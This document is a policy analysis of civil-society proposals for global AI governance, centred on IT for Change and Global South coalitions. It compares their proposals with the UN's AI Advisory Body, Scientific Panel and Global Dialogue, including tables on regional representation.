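The body turned out larger than planned. Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, lists 39 members from industry, government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. They served in a personal capacity, so company employees did not formally speak for their employers. This answers Chami's question about who represents whom only formally, since an executive who joins as an individual still has an interest in the outcome. The technology industry was pleased with the arrangement. Project DISCO's *Maximizing the Impact of the UN's Proposed Global Digital Compact* called the body a promising example of cooperation, because most expertise on AI lies outside governments.

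In its March 2024 response to the interim report, IT for Change called the proposals "an important starting point" but objected that "inclusive" governance had come to mean access to large companies' products, when it should mean the capacity to build. It asked for stronger language on the poor representation of developing countries. It also wanted the body to treat rights as non-negotiable in any risk assessment, protect people's right to debate how AI is designed and used, and look harder at ecological harm.

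Gurumurthy and Ashraf's submission on data that May was more specific. In it, IT for Change repeated the demands about shared data that Chami had made a year earlier, and also called for different sharing rules for different kinds of data and measures against the misuse of intellectual property law. In her submission on gender, Gurumurthy asked the body to identify the gender divide in AI region by region.

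### Which requests did the final report meet?

The UN AI Advisory Body went furthest on representation. Its report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, among them the OECD's AI principles, a G7 statement and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

| UN regional group | Countries in the group | In none of the seven initiatives |
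|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The body also reported that only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives. That number means little, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so at most seven countries could have joined them all. The figure of 118 is more meaningful, but it depends on leaving out UN agreements such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It counts the countries missing from smaller groups, most of which are led by rich countries.

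This is good evidence for Chami's claim that developing countries have had too little say, and for her view that the UN is the right place to correct it. It does not support her claim about companies, because governments issued the documents in the sample and chose whom to invite.

The body partly met other requests. It proposed a network and a global fund to build developing countries' capacity, which is close to what IT for Change means by "inclusive". It also recommended a global framework for AI training data. Gurumurthy and Chami wrote in October 2024 that the body's ideas on managing such data "may be a good starting point" for international principles. Many groups took part in the consultation, so it is impossible to say how much IT for Change's submissions contributed.

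The organisation got less on rights and the environment. The members wanted human rights law to guide AI governance and admitted that compliance "often rests on voluntarism", but the policy dialogue they recommended was only for sharing good practice and discussing common approaches. They listed AI's energy consumption among the risks, as they had in the interim report, but none of their seven recommendations is specifically about ecological harm.

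Scott Timcke, a researcher at the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, criticised the UN's report in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"* (2024). He found that it gave less prominence than its first draft to the concentration of power in the AI industry and the widening gap between countries. He also saw no concerted effort to direct investment to the Global South, despite the proposed fund, and too little attention to where data centres are and who controls them. Chami and Gurumurthy had criticised the Compact on similar grounds.

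Chami herself has been more positive about the body's work. In the 2025 interview, she praised its proposal to spread the benefits of innovation through a data commons, a pool of data under shared rules. She said there were plenty of ideas, but "the political will to implement them" was missing.

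## What do they propose instead, and how does it compare with what the UN has built?

Chami proposes new institutions mainly in two essays with Gurumurthy, from 2023 and August 2024. The Global Digital Justice Forum added other proposals in 2026. Most of these proposals would require governments or companies to provide funding or follow rules, while the UN's new AI bodies depend on advice, discussion and voluntary funding.

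### A treaty and a new agency

In 2023 Gurumurthy and Chami asked governments to start negotiating a treaty on digital human rights. They thought the UN's plan to "apply human rights online" would miss rights that arise only in a digital society, such as the right to stay out of a digital system or the rights of workers managed by algorithms. The treaty would protect groups as well as individuals, and would include a right to development, which poorer countries could use to claim a fairer share of the data economy.

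A treaty binds only the governments that ratify it. The United States, home to most of the largest technology companies, has objected even to a UN panel that writes non-binding reports, so it is unlikely to ratify a treaty. Other countries could still agree on common duties and impose them on American companies in their own markets. That would work better for large markets such as India or Brazil than for a small country that a company can threaten to leave.

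The same essay proposes a specialised UN agency for "frontier technologies and sustainability sciences". Gurumurthy and Chami compare it to the ITU, which governments created at the start of the telecommunications era. The agency would run its own programmes and coordinate the UN bodies that now share the work. The Scientific Panel's secretariat, for example, includes staff from the UN's digital office, the ITU and UNESCO, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

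An agency would need a permanent budget, which governments have not given even to the Panel or the Dialogue. The idea may also lack support. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026) wrote that a new institution to bridge the existing ones "is not something anyone is asking for". He works on digital technology at the UN's university and would prefer the UN to help separate arrangements work together. Two days after his article appeared, Finland and Norway launched an appeal to explore an international institution for the most advanced AI models. But the two countries want models tested before release, while Chami and Gurumurthy's agency would work mainly on development.

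### A digital tax and a public AI laboratory

Guterres first proposed the digital development tax in 2021, in the same report as the Compact. Multinational platform companies that have profited from the internet would have to help pay to connect people who lack it. Gurumurthy and Chami would spend the money more widely, on public platforms, data systems and AI in low- and middle-income countries. In their August 2024 essay for Bot Populi, they also mention a global tax on financial transactions, which civil society groups had suggested.

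Neither essay gives a rate for the digital tax or names a body to collect it. Getting governments to agree to the tax would be harder than settling these details. Governments discussed tax cooperation in 2025 at a UN conference on financing for development. According to the Global Digital Justice Forum's *No digital justice without fiscal justice*, they significantly weakened the ambitious wording during negotiations. They are therefore unlikely to agree soon on a new tax aimed at a few mostly American firms.

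The August 2024 essay also proposes an international research centre modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that governments fund together. The centre would not have to make a profit. It would own its computers and build foundation models, the large general models that other developers adapt.

The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions, expanded the idea in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (3 July 2026). They asked for a global public computing facility, with a central hub to coordinate research centres in many places and give researchers from developing countries access to computers. They pointed out that even open-source models often run on a company's infrastructure, so a free model does not end a country's dependence on companies.

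The comparison with CERN is weakest on running costs. Physicists can use a particle collider for decades, but AI chips go out of date within a few years. A public centre would face the upgrade costs that Gurumurthy and Chami say only the largest companies can afford, and its member governments would also have to agree on who gets computing time. The centre could avoid part of this problem by working on smaller models for uses that companies neglect, a research direction the essay suggests.

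The hub's location would matter too, because the host country could interfere with it politically. In 2023 Gurumurthy and Chami complained that ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, is exposed to such interference because it must remain incorporated in the United States. Spreading the hub's machines among several countries would reduce the risk but make the hub somewhat less efficient.

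### Sharing the benefits of data

Gurumurthy and Chami's plan for data borrows from the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources. They had in mind the large pools of health and food data that UN bodies were considering in 2023. An institution would decide who may use a pool and on what conditions. It would recognise the communities that the data came from, and users would have to share the benefits with them, either as money or in another form, such as training.

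This rule is harder to apply to data than to plants. A botanist can usually say where a seed came from, but a medical AI model may learn from millions of records in dozens of countries, and nobody can easily work out how much one clinic's records added. The August 2024 essay acknowledges that the world has no accepted framework for valuing data. A fixed fee for using the pool would avoid the calculation but would work much like a tax. Free genetic databases have also weakened the Nagoya Protocol itself.

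### Who owes what?

In a submission to the United Nations in May 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to make common but differentiated responsibilities a "ground norm" of AI governance. The principle comes from climate agreements, under which all countries have a duty to act but richer ones must do more. The coalition argues that developing countries have borne most of the long-term burden of the digital economy. In the July joint statement, it and the Global South Alliance said the principle would require richer countries to commit to paying for AI infrastructure and models that people in the South control.

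Climate negotiators can measure how much carbon each country has emitted. AI has no equivalent measure of past responsibility, and governments would argue over whether to count computing power, profits or something else. China would be particularly hard to classify. The joint statement blames "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" for dominating AI, but at the UN China negotiates alongside the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. China would be one of the largest contributors under a rule based on market power, but a recipient under one based on its usual negotiating partners.

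Sharing the gains has some official support. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, used its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) to call for a global framework that "facilitates benefit-sharing among all stakeholders".

### Could these proposals strengthen abusive governments?

Several of the proposals would give states more authority. In 2023, Gurumurthy and Chami proposed a binding agreement to recognise each state's "right and duty" to govern data for its citizens' development. The July 2026 statement calls for "development sovereignty" over data that crosses borders. A government could cite either phrase to justify spying on its critics.

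The United States has used this fear to oppose UN bodies in general. According to the Inquirer, an American representative said her government would not hand authority over AI to organisations that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". That is a poor argument against the Scientific Panel, which has no authority over anyone, but it would be a reasonable concern about a new agency or treaty.

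The treaty that Chami and her allies propose would cover abuses by states as well as companies. The *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), published in full by CIPESA, calls for strong personal data rights and a global moratorium on selling or using high-risk systems, including spyware, social scoring and remote biometric recognition. The moratorium would restrict governments directly, because police forces and intelligence agencies are obvious customers for such tools. But those same governments would have to agree to it and enforce it. Chami and Gurumurthy do not describe a court or inspector that could act against an unwilling state, although they end the 2023 essay by citing an African Union proposal for an international constitutional court.

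### The Scientific Panel

Several members of the Global Digital Justice Forum, including IT for Change, sent the UN a joint design for the Scientific Panel in February 2025. They asked for at most 50 members, ten from each of the UN's five regional groups, and a co-chair from the Global South. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* that they also wanted the UN to exclude "industry-backed actors".

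The coalition got its co-chair, which the UN General Assembly had required. On 3 March 2026 the Panel's members elected Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, alongside the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Panel has 40 members, which is below the coalition's maximum. But governments did not adopt equal regional shares, which would have meant eight members per region. The table groups the nationalities in the United Nations' *Panel Members* by UN region, with Türkiye under Western Europe and others.

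| UN regional group | Countries in the group | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 10 |
| Africa | 54 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 |

Africa has exactly an equal share, and Latin America has half that. The coalition's formula is also flawed, because it would give Eastern Europe's 23 countries as many seats as Africa's 54.

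The Panel is also less evenly spread than its members' nationalities suggest. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, found that more than half of the members work in Europe and North America, including nine in the United States. Only three of the eight Africans work in Africa, and one of those three leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Kherroubi Garcia does not think experts lose their knowledge of a country when they leave, and he welcomes the mix of experience. But a Senegalese professor at Princeton does less to build up research institutions in the South than one in Dakar.

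The coalition's demand to exclude industry failed. Besides the Microsoft employee, the Panel includes staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, the software company Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Some other members have founded companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) also recommended a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The argument for including industry is that companies employ many of the people who best understand advanced AI, and a panel without them might miss things that outsiders cannot see.

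Governments chose disclosure instead, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, pointed out that the report contained no individual declarations. It listed the Panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of undue influence. They recommended publishing the declarations and setting up a committee that could make members step aside when they have a conflict. This would meet part of the coalition's concern without banning anyone.

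Negotiators had also considered having a 20-person committee appoint the Panel. Under a May 2025 draft described in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, governments would elect half of the committee from their own nominees, and the Secretary-General would appoint the rest. The final resolution has no such committee. The Secretary-General's staff and two UN agencies reviewed more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and he proposed all 40 names to the General Assembly as a single list.

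The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's powers. Ukraine objected to the Russian member's links to state institutions, including the bank. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had asked for a vote.

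The Panel took up some of Chami's main themes in the preliminary report it presented in July. Tucker and colleagues credit the Panel with warning that a few countries and firms hold too much power over AI and that the Global South is being left out. They add that the report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and gives much less space to inequality and the harm existing systems do.

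### The first Global Dialogue

The two coalitions published their joint statement three days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, one has 45 member organisations and the other 26. Besides differentiated responsibilities, the moratorium and public computing, they wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious risk. They also called for fairer rules on data and the adoption of a proposed UN treaty that would make multinational companies answer for human rights abuses in their supply chains.

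The coalitions urged the Dialogue to "commit" to all this, which it had no power to do. Their moratorium also included autonomous weapons, which are outside the Dialogue's remit because it covers only civilian AI.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the meeting on 6 and 7 July drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. This was real progress on representation. If all the delegations came from the UN's 193 member states, the meeting drew at least 88 of the 118 countries that the AI advisory body had found missing from major initiatives elsewhere.

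On the first day, members of the Scientific Panel presented their report. The United Nations programme then set aside two hours for speeches by governments and one hour for a plenary with other participants, before smaller sessions on particular themes. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the meeting, later wrote a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw views converging:

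- AI can help development if countries build capacity and do not settle for access alone.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Governments must protect human rights, especially those of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

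The first point is close to IT for Change's March 2024 comments to the advisory body. None of the four points includes the moratorium, the treaty on companies, differentiated responsibilities or a public computing facility. Governments now describe the problem much as Chami does, but they have not agreed on who should pay to fix it.

Later in July, five civil society coalitions, including the Global Digital Justice Forum, reported on the meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs and called the Dialogue "an important start", but found that too few women and Indigenous people were heard and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk to each other directly. The coalitions asked the UN to help people obtain visas, give speakers two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and find another way to contribute for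 people who cannot attend or get a turn to speak.

They did not say how many people had missed the Geneva meeting for lack of a visa. The request will matter more in 2027, when participants will need permission to enter the United States, whose government opposes the Dialogue.

The five coalitions' policy recommendations were also more cautious than the July statement. They kept the precautionary principle and called for bans or moratoria on the most dangerous uses of AI, but left out differentiated responsibilities and the public computing facility. The other coalitions may not have supported these demands, or the demands may have seemed out of place in a report about what people had discussed. The coalitions also differed in emphasis from developing countries' governments. They wanted governments to treat AI as a human rights issue "rather than solely a developmental one", while the South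 Centre had told the same meeting that for the Global South AI was "first and foremost a development issue". Chami wants both, but a government may find it easier to ask for computers than to accept limits on surveillance.

### Where governments stood in autumn 2026

Leaders discussed AI again at the General Assembly in September. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from 11 countries, which show no common position among developing countries on binding rules.

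President Erdoğan of Türkiye came closest to Chami's request when he asked for a UN convention on AI. Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules, and South Africa asked for an African role in writing them. But Nigeria's vice president said his country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia", and Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models and strategy, which fits Chami's demand for national autonomy but doesn't amount to support for a treaty. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow the most advanced AI, but warned that slowing down must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

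Developing countries agreed more readily on the need for skills, technology and money. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, a major source of the cobalt used in electronics, backed a fund to build AI capacity. Guterres had called for $3 billion for such a fund, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*, but the fund was still a proposal in September 2026.

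The fund would also work differently from Chami and Gurumurthy's tax. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* says the UN has been studying voluntary options, including a global fund, a platform to coordinate regional funds, and contributions in kind. It warns that technology companies could use donations to gain political influence or privileged access. A company that pays a tax cannot choose which countries benefit or withdraw the money when it dislikes a policy. Voluntary contributions are easier to agree on, and even $3 billion would pay for a lot of training and shared equipment, but they leave donors with the power that Chami objects to.

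Meanwhile, some governments were building their own arrangements. Schoemaker notes that China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, while the United States leads a group called Pax Silica that coordinates supplies of materials for AI computing. Each group chooses its members. Countries with little to offer may have to accept whatever terms they are offered, and Schoemaker thinks this is why they defend the UN most strongly.

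The scope of the 2027 review of the Compact is still open. The President of the General Assembly will appoint diplomats to lead the review, and Schoemaker wants them to examine whether all the competing arrangements serve the countries outside them. In a narrower review, governments would only check progress on the Compact's existing promises. The treaty, tax and agency that Chami and Gurumurthy propose are not among those promises, so a narrow review would probably leave them out.
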